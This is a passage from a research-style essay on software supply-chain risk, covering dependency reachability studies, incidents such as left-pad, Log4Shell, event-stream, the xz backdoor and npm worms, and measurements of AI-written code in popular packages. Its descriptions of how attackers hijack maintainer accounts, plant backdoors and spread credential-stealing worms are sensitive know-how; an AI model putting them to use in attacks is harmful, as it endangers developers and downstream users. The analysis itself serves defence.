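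More than a million releases, about 40% of the dataset, had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, but only about 14,000 of them, or 1.2%, had a path to the vulnerable code. Over a chain of three links, a survival rate of 1.2% would correspond to a probability p of about 0.23 per link. Direct dependencies accounted for 56% of the affected releases, and the first three levels of dependencies for 94%.

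The size of the reduction varied a great deal between libraries, as three of the most widespread vulnerabilities show.

| Library with the flaw | Releases with the flaw in their dependencies | Releases with a path to it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 | 0.5% |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 | 0.06% |
| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 | 3.0% |

Only a fifth as many releases depended on the flawed version of dom4j as on that of jackson-databind, but more releases could call the flawed code in dom4j. Ranking the two flaws for repair by the number of dependent releases would have put them in the wrong order. Mir and colleagues conclude that popularity may be a worse guide to a package's impact than people had thought.

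The result covers only one year of one registry, and only vulnerabilities whose fixes the software could locate. A path on the graph also doesn't prove that a program is vulnerable, because the program may never pass the function an input that triggers the flaw. In that respect, 1.2% is too high. The analysis took two months on a server with two 64-core processors, which helps explain why so few studies cover a whole registry this way.

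### Newer evidence on unused code

Later work supports the objection. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) examined scanners that compare a project's list of components with vulnerability databases. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, 92.0% were false positives. Most of these disappeared when the researchers looked at which functions the projects called.

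*CAPE* (2026) describes a method that dismisses a vulnerability as a false positive if no path leads from the program's entry points to the vulnerable component. A program can use a component without reaching its faulty function, so this method will keep some alerts that Mir and colleagues' function-level method would clear.

Scanners often can't determine whether a vulnerability is reachable. *FIKA* (2026) compares its own analysis of Java projects with that of Semgrep, a widely used scanner. In seven modules of the data-processing system Flink and the route planner GraphHopper, Semgrep classified vulnerabilities as reachable in 27 cases and left 95 undetermined. For those 95, *FIKA* found only ten places where the project's code contained a relevant call, and it judged nine of them reachable. Most of the undetermined cases were therefore probably harmless, but a developer who dismissed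 them all would have been wrong about some.

Some software installs dependencies it never uses. *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages* (2024) studied packages that use an older but still common JavaScript format, and found that 10.7% of their 280 direct dependencies and 56.2% of their 21,334 indirect dependencies were never used. For Java, *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded which code ran under a particular workload. They could remove 68% of the libraries' compiled code and 20% of their dependencies. When they substituted the reduced libraries in 988 client projects, 81% still compiled and passed their tests.

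Tiny packages would probably show a smaller reduction. The biggest falls in Mir and colleagues' table are for large libraries, from which each dependent needs only a small part. The npm package escape-html has 327,489 dependents but only one function, so any program that uses the package must use that function. The same would be true of most small utilities that begin in hobby projects. This is an inference from package size, and it would be worth measuring because the advice to review by stakes is most in doubt for such packages.

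### Calls that the graphs miss

Call graphs can also miss code that does run, which is the dangerous kind of error. Many languages let a program pass a function like any other value and call it later under another name. Anyone reading the source then sees a call to a variable and has to work out which function it will hold.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured how often functions that static analysis marks as unreachable actually run. They used the analysis tool Joern to build call graphs for two Python command-line programs, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern's graph had no path to 123 of 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for website subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran.

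Most of the missing links in Sublist3r came from one piece of code, which loops through a list of search-engine classes and creates an object from each without naming the class at the point of the call. In asciinema, many of the missing calls are not written in the source. Python, for example, automatically runs set-up and clean-up functions around a "with" block. A few missing links caused most of the errors, because everything beyond a missing link also looks unreachable. Restoring four links would have made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable in the graph. The graph also wrongly ruled out code containing five findings from security rules.

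These error rates don't apply to Python in general, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs for a disagreement between Joern's graph and one drawn up by hand. They also cite broader studies. In 39 Python projects, another tool's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that researchers observed when the software ran. A tool for npm missed 47.6% of the cases identified manually. Graphs for 31 Java programs were more complete, containing a median of 88% of what researchers observed.

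The Java study's main finding therefore looks fairly safe. Even if Mir and colleagues had missed half of the affected releases, the share would rise only from 1.2% to 2.4%. They also started from every non-private method, so a gap near a program's entry point would have hidden less from them than it did in asciinema. But it would be a mistake to apply their 1.2% to JavaScript or Python, where this problem is worst.

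Package graphs can also miss dependencies, because Python packages often include precompiled libraries, written in languages such as C, that the manifest need not list. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) found 39 packages whose bundled libraries had a known vulnerability that Python code could reach. For each package, the researchers wrote a small program and used a debugger to confirm that it reached the vulnerable function. A count based on registry metadata would have missed these cases.

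### What reach means for accidental bugs

Package reach is an upper limit on how many published dependents an ordinary mistake can affect, whether a person or an AI model made it. The actual number is usually far lower. Most packages have no dependents, and when a package does have them, many never call the faulty function. This supports the advice to review code according to its stakes, since the typical weekend project that nobody reads will harm few people besides its author.

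This is less reassuring to the maintainer of a package with hundreds of thousands of dependents. If 0.5% of 233,430 releases can call flawed code, that is still more than a thousand releases, and the maintainer can't tell which ones, even with a package graph. The hospital's program could be connected to any of them. If the maintainer has to choose which changes to read closely, knowing which functions her dependents call would help her more than knowing how many dependents she has.

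An accident can also stop a program from building or starting, whichever of the package's functions it uses. This can happen when a new release leaves out a file that it needs to load, or when the maintainer deletes the package from the registry. For these failures, the package graph gives roughly the right number of affected programs, at least among those that install the bad release or build without a saved copy.

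All the vulnerability counts are also limited to published flaws. For the npm flaws in Robinson and colleagues' database, the median time from the first vulnerable release to publication was about five years and eleven months. The databases therefore mostly describe code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Unless AI tools for finding flaws greatly shorten that delay, many of the mistakes AI models made in 2025 and 2026 will not appear in such counts for years.

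### What reach means for hostile releases

An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a package can run code without anyone calling a particular function. npm lets packages run scripts during installation, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that these run with the user's permissions. A script can read saved passwords and send them to the attacker before the developer has opened the program. Some newer package managers block installation scripts unless the user allows them. But code at the top level of a JavaScript package still runs as soon as a program loads the package, and by default it has the same access to files and the network as the rest of the program. The attacker can also put the malicious code in whichever function dependents use most.

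Call-graph results therefore don't show that a project is safe from hostile releases. The CommonJS packages never used 56.2% of their indirect dependencies, but those dependencies remain on the developer's machine, and their installation scripts would still run. Most studies leave out development dependencies, but these should be counted too, because a developer's computer often holds the passwords and keys needed to publish other software. In 2018, attackers compromised eslint-scope, part of a code-checking tool. When Zimmermann and colleagues included packages' direct development dependencies, they found that eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages. Testing libraries such as JUnit matter for the same reason, although Java packages have no installation scripts, so an attacker would have to wait for the tests to run.

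Package reach is still an upper limit on how many projects a hostile release harms, because the release harms only those that install it before somebody removes it. A lockfile protects a project that doesn't update during that time. The total damage depends on how quickly people notice, how many projects update automatically, and what the attacker can do with the affected machines, none of which appears in a dependency graph. But reach is far better suited to hostile releases than to bugs as a measure of how many projects an attacker could try to harm through one package.

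The stakes of the original project are almost irrelevant to an attacker, who would want control of inherits or ms because of who installs them, however trivial their code is. A careful earlier review of every line would not help if the attacker can take over the maintainer's account and upload a different version. It makes sense to protect publishing rights according to reach, and the finding about 140 maintainers is most useful for this. Code review matters more when the attacker has no account to use and sends a pull request instead. Zimmermann and colleagues list this among the ways to take over a package. The legitimate maintainer merges the change and publishes it without realising what it does. A maintainer who has got used to accepting plausible code without reading it would be easier to fool.

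## Incidents in which small packages harmed large systems

A dependency graph shows how far a failure could spread, while incident reports record how far some failures did spread and what they damaged. The reports can't show how often small packages cause harm, because they leave out packages that never harmed anyone, and most packages have no dependents to harm. They also leave out attacks that nobody has found, which biases them in the other direction. People wrote most of the code in the cases below, much of it before coding agents existed, so the cases are evidence of how harm spreads from small packages rather than of what AI adds to it.

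### left-pad: a package disappears

In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu maintained left-pad, eleven lines of JavaScript that add spaces or zeroes to the front of a string until it is long enough. He also had a package called kik, a name the messaging company Kik wanted. When they couldn't agree, Kik appealed to npm, the company that ran the registry. npm said it awarded the name to Kik because most people looking for "kik" would expect the messaging company. Koçulu then deleted all 273 of his packages, including left-pad, without warning their users.

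Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute. Babel, a tool that converts modern JavaScript into a form older browsers can run, and the text editor Atom both depended on left-pad through another package, line-numbers. Within ten minutes, a developer named Cameron Westland published an identical replacement. He had to number it 1.0.0 because npm doesn't let a new owner reuse old version numbers, but line-numbers required exactly 0.0.3. Requiring an exact version usually protects a project from bad updates, but here it kept builds failing until npm restored 0.0.3 from a backup at 4:55 p.m.

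The failure spread widely but did limited damage. For about two and a half hours, many developers couldn't build or install their software, but programs they had already built kept running. BTW Media notes that nobody has established how many builds failed.

Reading the eleven lines more carefully would not have prevented the outage, because there was nothing wrong with them. npm responded by making it harder to withdraw a package that others depend on. npm's *Incident report* describes a similar outage in January 2018, which the company itself caused by wrongly blocking all 102 packages of one user, some of which many other packages needed.

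### Log4Shell: a flaw that stayed for eight years

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do, such as a line for each failed login. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it, some of them alongside full-time jobs. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fill in part of a log message by looking up a value elsewhere, even on another machine. Programs routinely log text from outsiders, and nobody noticed that an outsider who got the right text into a log could make the program fetch and run the outsider's code.

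Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell, and attackers were soon scanning the whole internet for it. Google counted about 17,000 packages on Maven Central that depended on the faulty component, and many private programs did too. Quebec took nearly 4,000 government websites offline as a precaution. The Belgian defence ministry confirmed that intruders had used the flaw against its network. Apache's first repair was incomplete, so users had to update several times that month. Many first had to find Log4j in their systems.

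The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, examined the episode in 2022. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade, but it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It also thought a security-focused review might have found the flaw in 2013.

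The Log4j case is the closest to what people fear from unread AI-written code, because the feature was plausible and useful but could be dangerous when used in a way its author hadn't pictured. An earlier version of Log4j was already in wide use by 2013, so anyone following the advice to review by stakes would have recommended reading the change closely. But the volunteers were short of time and security expertise, and a better estimate of the stakes wouldn't have given them more of either.

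### event-stream and xz: maintainers who hand over the keys

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, which had between one and two million downloads a week in 2018. By then he earned nothing from it and hadn't used it for years. In the formula for C(v), his local stakes had fallen almost to zero while the inherited criticality stayed high. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes how a newcomer called right9ctrl gained Tarr's trust by making a series of useful contributions, and Tarr then handed over the package.

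In September 2018 the new owner of event-stream published a release with one extra dependency, flatmap-stream, a package made for the attack. Its hidden code was meant to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet and did nothing in other projects. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports 8 million downloads before discovery. Very few of those could have led to a theft, because the attacker targeted only one of the package's dependents.

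The discovery depended heavily on luck. In October a developer began investigating why nodemon, a popular development tool, was printing an odd warning. On 20 November a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency, which had gone unnoticed for two and a half months, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event stream*. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the registry's security team learned of it on 26 November, removed the malicious releases and took over event-stream.

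The takeover of xz was slower and more ambitious. xz is a set of data compression tools and a library that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him helpful patches. In 2022 other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin, who had already mentioned health problems, to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the releases.

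The xz release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but several Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts a machine's services, and systemd's library loaded the one from xz. The login program therefore loaded the compression library by a route that neither project's developers had chosen.

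Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring performance on a test machine when he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March. Distributions went back to older versions within days. The bad releases had mostly reached test versions and other distributions that update quickly, so many servers were protected because they usually update slowly. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it could have reached servers in hospitals and banks.

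Part of the malicious code was in the archive that distributions downloaded but not in the public repository, so anyone reading the repository would have missed that part. By then, relying on the project's own reviewers meant relying on Jia Tan.

### Stolen accounts and worms

An attacker can steal a maintainer's account in minutes instead of spending months winning a maintainer's trust. On 8 September 2025 Josh Junon, who helped maintain chalk, debug and other small npm packages, followed a link in an email that impersonated npm's support team. The attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The code was meant to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The harm was unusually small for packages so widely used. Users noticed quickly, the malicious versions were available for about two hours, and by early estimates the attackers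 made less than $1,000.

The Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads by itself, appeared a week later. It collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed an infected package. If any of these allowed publishing on npm, the worm added itself to the other packages that the same person maintained. It infected more than 500 packages in September, and a second version infected nearly 800 in November. Trust Wallet, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, later connected a theft of about $8.5 million from its customers to keys exposed in the November attack.

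TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that people claiming to belong to TeamPCP, a criminal group, published the worm's source code in May 2026 and that copycats followed. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) describes attackers putting backdoors into 32 packages under the official npm name of Red Hat, a large software company.

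In March 2026, TeamPCP compromised Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models, automatically downloaded the altered scanner, and the attackers went on to steal keys from organisations that used LiteLLM. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, security firms later found credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including the London Stock Exchange Group, Deutsche Bahn and the defence company Thales. The attack had reached these organisations in two steps, through Trivy and then LiteLLM. Some of the credentials still worked in August, though their theft doesn't prove that anyone used them to enter the organisations' systems. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers used stolen GitHub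 access to release malicious versions of LiteLLM again in October.

### ChainDrop and the limits of provenance

The largest npm worm of 2026 began with keyv, a library that lets a program store and look up values the same way whichever database it uses. Jared Wray maintained keyv and several related caching packages, which keep data readily available for reuse. Likhith's report for the security company StepSecurity, *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), reconstructs the morning of 4 August.

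| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Someone using Wray's GitHub account adds malicious files to keyv |
| 09:35 | keyv 6.0.0 appears on npm |
| 09:38 | The worm publishes its first infected package outside Wray's projects |
| 10:17 | A user raises the first public alarm |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing infected releases |
| About 11:15 | New installations of keyv receive the safe version 5.6.0 again |
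| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 infected versions |

Only 11 of the 444 packages were Wray's. The worm reached the other 433 through accounts whose keys it had stolen along the way, including those of the delivery company Deliveroo and the data company Qlik. Because it moved through publishers' accounts, it could spread between packages that had no dependency link.

Estimates of the attack's size vary widely. The security company Aikido counted 868 packages and 1,381 versions, which is more packages but fewer versions than StepSecurity counted. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that trackers' counts ranged from about 400 to over 2,200 affected items. Most of these counts date from the first day or two. The figure of two billion monthly installs in Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*,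 reflects the packages' normal popularity across all versions, but the infected releases were available for hours. A project that accepted keyv ^5.0.0 would not have received 6.0.0, although the infected releases of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were numbered as routine bug fixes and could have reached projects automatically. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, detected the worm running in 10 environments and later saw victims' traffic on four continents. Unit 42 sees only some networks, so the true number is probably much higher, but nothing suggests that it was near two billion.

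The infected keyv release also had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a project built a package release. Projects can let npm accept releases straight from their automated build on GitHub, so the maintainer doesn't have to keep a publishing key that someone could steal. The attacker changed the source through Wray's account, and the normal build then published the infected release. The record was accurate because keyv's own workflow had built the release from keyv's own repository. ChainDrop thus showed that a release with valid provenance can still be unsafe. When attackers compromised the npm package axios in March 2026, they used a stolen publishing key, and the missing provenance was the clearest warning.

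Other attackers soon got the same result. On 28 August, ten malicious versions of the code generator openapi-react-query-codegen appeared on npm. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the worm inside them could also spread to the Python and Ruby registries.

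*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September attack that had little effect. Someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to release a malicious version of dforge-mcp, again with valid provenance. The first attempt broke the package's installation. The second worked, but it was up for less than 36 minutes and affected only people who both installed and started the program. The security company CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had broken into any organisation. It said of the weakness, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The provenance record is still useful for tracing a bad release back to the change that caused it.

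### Which attacks came from states

Investigators have linked some of these attacks to North Korea. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* that Amazon attributed four attacks to a single group that took over maintainers' accounts. Amazon also warned that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) covers a campaign that may go back to February 2025. The operators have used fake job interviews, hijacked packages and developers' stolen GitHub keys.

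The same article quotes Unit 42's distinction between criminals, who release worms to steal whatever they can, and North Korean state groups, which use registries to break into particular companies. The distinction helps explain motives but is hard to apply to a single incident. The code in the dforge-mcp attack led CloudSEK to a file that exactly matched PolinRider's, but CloudSEK's one independent check did not confirm the North Korean link. Shared code is even weaker evidence of who is behind a Shai-Hulud attack, because anyone can now download the source. ChainDrop shuts itself down on computers set to Russian, a habit of Russian-speaking criminals that others can easily imitate. Many researchers suspected a state was behind xz because the operation took over two years and offered no quick profit, but that is an inference from how the operation was run.

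State involvement matters here mainly because state-backed groups can be patient. A group that can spend two years on one compression library can also search for obscure packages with important dependents, and it may know more about those dependents than the maintainer does.

### What a higher tier would have caught

Suppose that somebody had ranked packages by use before each incident and given the most important ones extra protection.

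| Case | Likely rank beforehand | Protection that might have worked |
|---|---|---|
| left-pad | High, despite its trivial code | A block on deleting packages that others need |
| Log4j | High | A security review of the 2013 feature |
| event-stream | High | Checks on the new owner and the new dependency |
| xz | High if the ranking covered Linux distributions | An independent comparison of the release with the public source |
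| chalk and debug | High | A login method that a fake website can't capture |
| keyv | High | A second person's approval for every release |
| dforge-mcp | Probably low | The same approval, which a low tier would be unlikely to require |

Most of these packages would have been easy to place in a high tier. Deciding what the tier should require is harder, because the protections in the table have little in common. If a high tier had required only closer code review, it would have had a fair chance of catching the Log4j flaw but not much else. Review could not have prevented left-pad's deletion, the keyv attacker had enough access to skip it, and the xz attacker was one of the project's reviewers.

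npm already had a tier of sorts in 2025. Since 2022 it had required a second login step from maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. Junon had one, and the fake website captured his one-time code along with his password. A stronger requirement, such as a physical security key that works only on the real site, would probably have stopped that attack. It would not have stopped right9ctrl or Jia Tan, who had their access by invitation.

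A ranking made in advance can also underrate packages that hardly anyone uses yet. flatmap-stream, the package right9ctrl used in the attack, had no dependents when it first appeared, so any ranking by use would have put it at the bottom. It became dangerous the day event-stream added it as a dependency. The ranking would have had to change that day, or event-stream's high tier would have had to cover all its dependencies.

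Worms make this problem worse. If a maintainer of a popular library installs an obscure package that steals her keys, everyone who depends on the library is at risk, even though the library doesn't depend on the obscure package. CloudSEK suspects that the dforge-mcp attack started in a similar way, with a malicious extension or package on a developer's machine. A package's value to this kind of thief depends on what the people who install it can publish. C(v) counts only dependents, so it would miss this even if every count were correct.

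## How much AI-written code is in widely used packages

How much AI adds to the risk of such incidents depends partly on how much of the code in important packages AI wrote. Registries don't record this, so researchers look for traces in each project's history. Most projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores every set of changes as a commit, with an author's name and a short message. A project's files and their history make up its repository. Some AI tools identify themselves in the commits they help write, but others leave no trace.

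### Traces of AI in a project's history

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched for four kinds of trace left by AI coding agents in World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories.

| Trace | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account as author | The agent OpenHands commits under one registered name | Misses agents that work under a person's name |
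| A line in the commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Users can turn it off |
| A tag on the author's name | "(aider)" after a developer's name | Developers can omit it, and a search for "Claude" also finds people called Claude |
| A configuration file | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for the agent | Doesn't show which code the agent wrote, if any |

The number of AI-written commits researchers find can depend heavily on which trace they search for. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits under the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they also searched the commit messages, the total rose to 850,157. The account search had no false positives in the sample they checked by hand, but it found only 3.3% of the commits they could detect.

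Even the larger total leaves out a lot of AI work. Codex, OpenAI's agent, usually submits its changes as pull requests. Many maintainers squash a pull request when they accept it, which replaces its commits with a single new one that may not name the agent. A separate dataset lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, so counting only commits misses nearly all of Codex's work. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in the same dataset.

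In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched files, commits and pull requests in 128,018 established GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had used agents by 21 February 2026, and between 31.63% and 38.23% by the end of May. To avoid false positives, they ignored ambiguous evidence such as files called CONVENTIONS.md, which one agent uses for its instructions but many projects use for rules meant for people. They counted a project as an adopter if they found a single trace, so these figures don't show how much of its code came from an agent.

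A few developers credit AI in code comments. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) collected 35,278 such comments from Python and JavaScript files in 12,944 repositories. These comments can identify the exact function that a model wrote, but only when a developer adds them.

The remaining method is to examine the code itself. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish human from AI-written Python functions. The human examples came from 2018, before capable models existed, and the researchers had AI generate similar functions for comparison (2025 preprint). They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of the Python functions that US developers added or substantially changed on GitHub. A search for signatures would have missed most of this code, because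 coding agents were rare then and the autocompletion tools that many developers used left no mark in Git.

The classifier could mislabel code if human style has changed since 2018 or if newer models write differently from the ones that produced its AI examples. Its results also cover public Python code in general, most of which no other project depends on.

### The most-depended-on packages

The best evidence on important packages is a scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the most-depended-on packages from sixteen registries. It covers the year to 29 July 2026 and counts a commit as marked if it has at least one of four explicit signs:

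- an AI agent as its author
- an AI tool in a co-author line
- an "Assisted-By" line that names an AI tool or model
- a credit line in a format specific to one tool.

The scan excludes merge commits, which join earlier changes. It checks the names in "Assisted-By" lines, because people also use those lines to thank one another. Over the year, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) had an AI mark, but the share rose steeply.

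| | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits with any mark | 0.48% | 5.32% |
| Commits that credit AI assistance | 0.08% | 4.92% |
| Commits with an agent as author | 0.40% | 0.41% |
| Active repositories with a marked commit | 2.4% | 15.4% |

Nearly all the growth came from commits that credited both a person and a tool. The overall share passed 3% in February 2026 and 5% in March, then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%. The jump came from commits with Claude Code co-author lines, which rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March. Anthropic released two new models in February. Copilot's co-author lines rose only from 1 to 2 and Cursor's from 1 to 48, though other tools' counts should also have risen sharply if developers had simply become more open about using AI.

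Of the 3,533 repositories active during the year, 687 had at least one marked commit. Ten repositories produced 40.8% of the marked commits, and a hundred produced 84.9%. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest share of marked commits of any large registry at 6.84%, but 95.6% of its marked commits came from repositories belonging to Microsoft and related organisations. Without those repositories, its share was 0.88%. The share was 3.72% for npm, 2.57% for PyPI and 1.60% for Maven.

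A program with many dependencies can still easily include a package from one of the 687 repositories that accepted marked AI work during the year, since they make up about 12% of the repositories scanned. If the hospital's scheduling program used packages from 100 scanned repositories chosen at random, about 12 of those repositories would be among the 687.

These percentages describe new changes, but the hospital runs all the code a package has accumulated, and most of the code in older packages is probably still human-written. AI's share of commits may understate its share of new lines, though, because a commit counts once however many lines it changes. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, while human commits in the same projects added 28. If AI commits in the most-depended-on packages were larger on average by the same ratio,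 they would have made up 5.32% of commits in July but nearly 10% of the added lines.

### Why another count found under 1%

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* gives a much lower figure. The analyst firm examined about 24,000 commits to fifteen important projects in the first half of 2026 and found signs of AI on less than 1% of them. It looked for only two of the four signs: an agent as author and an AI tool in a co-author line.

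The shorter list of signs explains little of the difference. On the same fifteen projects, excluding merge commits, RedMonk's two signs give 0.54% and all four give 1.05%. On the most-depended-on packages over the same six months, two signs give 3.57% and four give 4.13%. Adding signs therefore raises the result by about half a percentage point, while changing the projects raises it by about three.

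RedMonk chose its projects partly by how many contributors they had, and deliberately favoured C, an older language. The larger set consists of the projects at the top of each registry's dependency graph, including many smaller, newer ones that companies run. Both choices are reasonable, but the larger set is better suited to studying inherited criticality. Marked commits are unevenly distributed in both samples. In RedMonk's, two projects had 73% of them and almost half had none.

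Both results are lower bounds because they leave out AI work that nobody marked. In the larger scan, 125 of the 353 repositories with instruction files for coding agents had no marked commit during the year, which is some sign of unmarked work. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and hardly used it, while others probably committed its work under people's names.

A mark can also overstate AI's part, since a co-author line shows that a tool took part but not that it wrote most of the change. This may be a minor problem, because Khosravani and Mockus classed only seven of the 146 genuine commit-message matches they checked as human-written commits with an AI co-author. At least one in twenty recent changes to the most-depended-on packages probably involved AI, but the full share is unknown.

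### New packages

The scan covers changes to packages that already have dependents, but AI-written code can also start out in a new package that gains dependents later. Among 100 projects with instructions for GitHub Copilot, Khosravani and Mockus found one group that had added the instructions within a week of starting and another that had added them years later. New projects seem to use agents more than older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found traces of agents in 63.46% of 52 new Microsoft repositories, compared with 30.73% of 934 older ones.

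The number of new packages is also rising quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares growth in three periods: before ChatGPT, between ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, and since then. On crates.io, the Rust registry, the monthly number of new packages grew by an average of 39% a year in the first period, 19% in the second and 123% in the third. On PyPI, the rates were 26%, 1% and 23%, so growth returned to roughly its old pace. The trend also turned upwards on the Ruby and PHP registries.

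Malo and colleagues tried to exclude short-lived packages, for example by counting a new PyPI project only if it had a second release within 90 days, but the acceleration remained. They don't conclude that agents caused it, because the best-fitting date for the change differs between registries, and spam or new registry policies could also have affected the counts. Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software, lists AI as one reason for the faster growth of crates.io, alongside Rust's popularity and more automated building.

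Earlier evidence from Python had pointed the other way. On 12 March 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal reported in *So where are all the AI apps?* that there was no general surge on PyPI, and attributed the few spikes to floods of spam and malware. They also looked at how often the 15,000 most downloaded packages released updates, and found the clearest change in packages about AI. Recent ones had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for other popular packages. Money and enthusiasm for AI could explain that difference just as well as faster programming could.

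The finding of no surge soon went out of date. More than 25,000 new packages appeared on PyPI in March, nearly twice as many as in March 2025, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note in April that something had changed. Their scepticism about raw totals is still useful. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) reports a 30% rise in weekly releases since 2025, but that figure counts new versions, not just new packages, and one project published 392 in a single day.

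Staltz (2026) reports in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* that the number of new npm packages rose from about 40,000 a month before 2026 to about 100,000 in May. To estimate AI's contribution, he measured the share of packages whose README, the file that introduces a package, contained an em dash, which AI models use often. That share rose from about 5% to about 30%.

A dash in the README is a crude test for AI-written code, because a model can write the README for a package that a person coded, and people use dashes too. Packages with a dash rose from about 2,000 a month to 30,000, but packages without one also rose, from about 38,000 to 70,000. Many of those could be AI-written too, but there is no way to tell from this count.

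Staltz also counted new packages with at least 100 weekly downloads, which rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000. He calls them real and reusable, though he allows that the popularity of some may be inflated. A hundred downloads is weak evidence that anyone depends on a package, because automated systems download packages too. Staltz's employer, Socket, copies and scans new packages within minutes. It sells protection against risky dependencies, and he ends his article by calling automated analysis a baseline requirement, which is a reason to be careful with his conclusion that AI now controls the supply chain. But independent counts from other registries also show rapid growth.

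### Few signs of adoption so far

Commits show the same growth on a larger scale. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public GitHub commits that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. The total is rough because mirrored repositories can add duplicates and many uses of AI leave no credit. GitHub's search also gives only approximate totals for large queries. *The AI coding tool index* reports that a search for July 2026 returned about 9.5 million commits, then about 11 million when repeated seconds later.

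Very few AI-credited commits go into the packages that matter most. The repositories in the large scan had about 51,000 commits a month in the first half of 2026. If they had a similar number in July, about 2,700 were marked as involving AI, or roughly one for every 4,000 AI-credited commits on GitHub. The two counts use different signs of AI involvement, so the ratio is approximate, but it would still be very small if it were off by a factor of ten. Most AI-written code is going into projects that few others depend on, which is consistent with the advice to review by stakes.

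The 2,700 commits also look manageable to review. They came from 276 repositories, an average of about ten each for the month, although a few busy projects had far more. The marks don't show whether anyone has already read a change.

New packages are harder to assess. *Wild growth of crates (lib.rs website)* reports that nearly a third of all Rust packages had appeared in the previous six months, and that new ones were arriving at 25,000 a month. The operator of lib.rs, a website that ranks Rust packages, can't tell whether a package with no users is undiscovered, needed by few people, or bad. Like Willison, he finds that the old signs of care no longer help much, since a project of 10,000 lines can now take as little effort as 100 lines once did.

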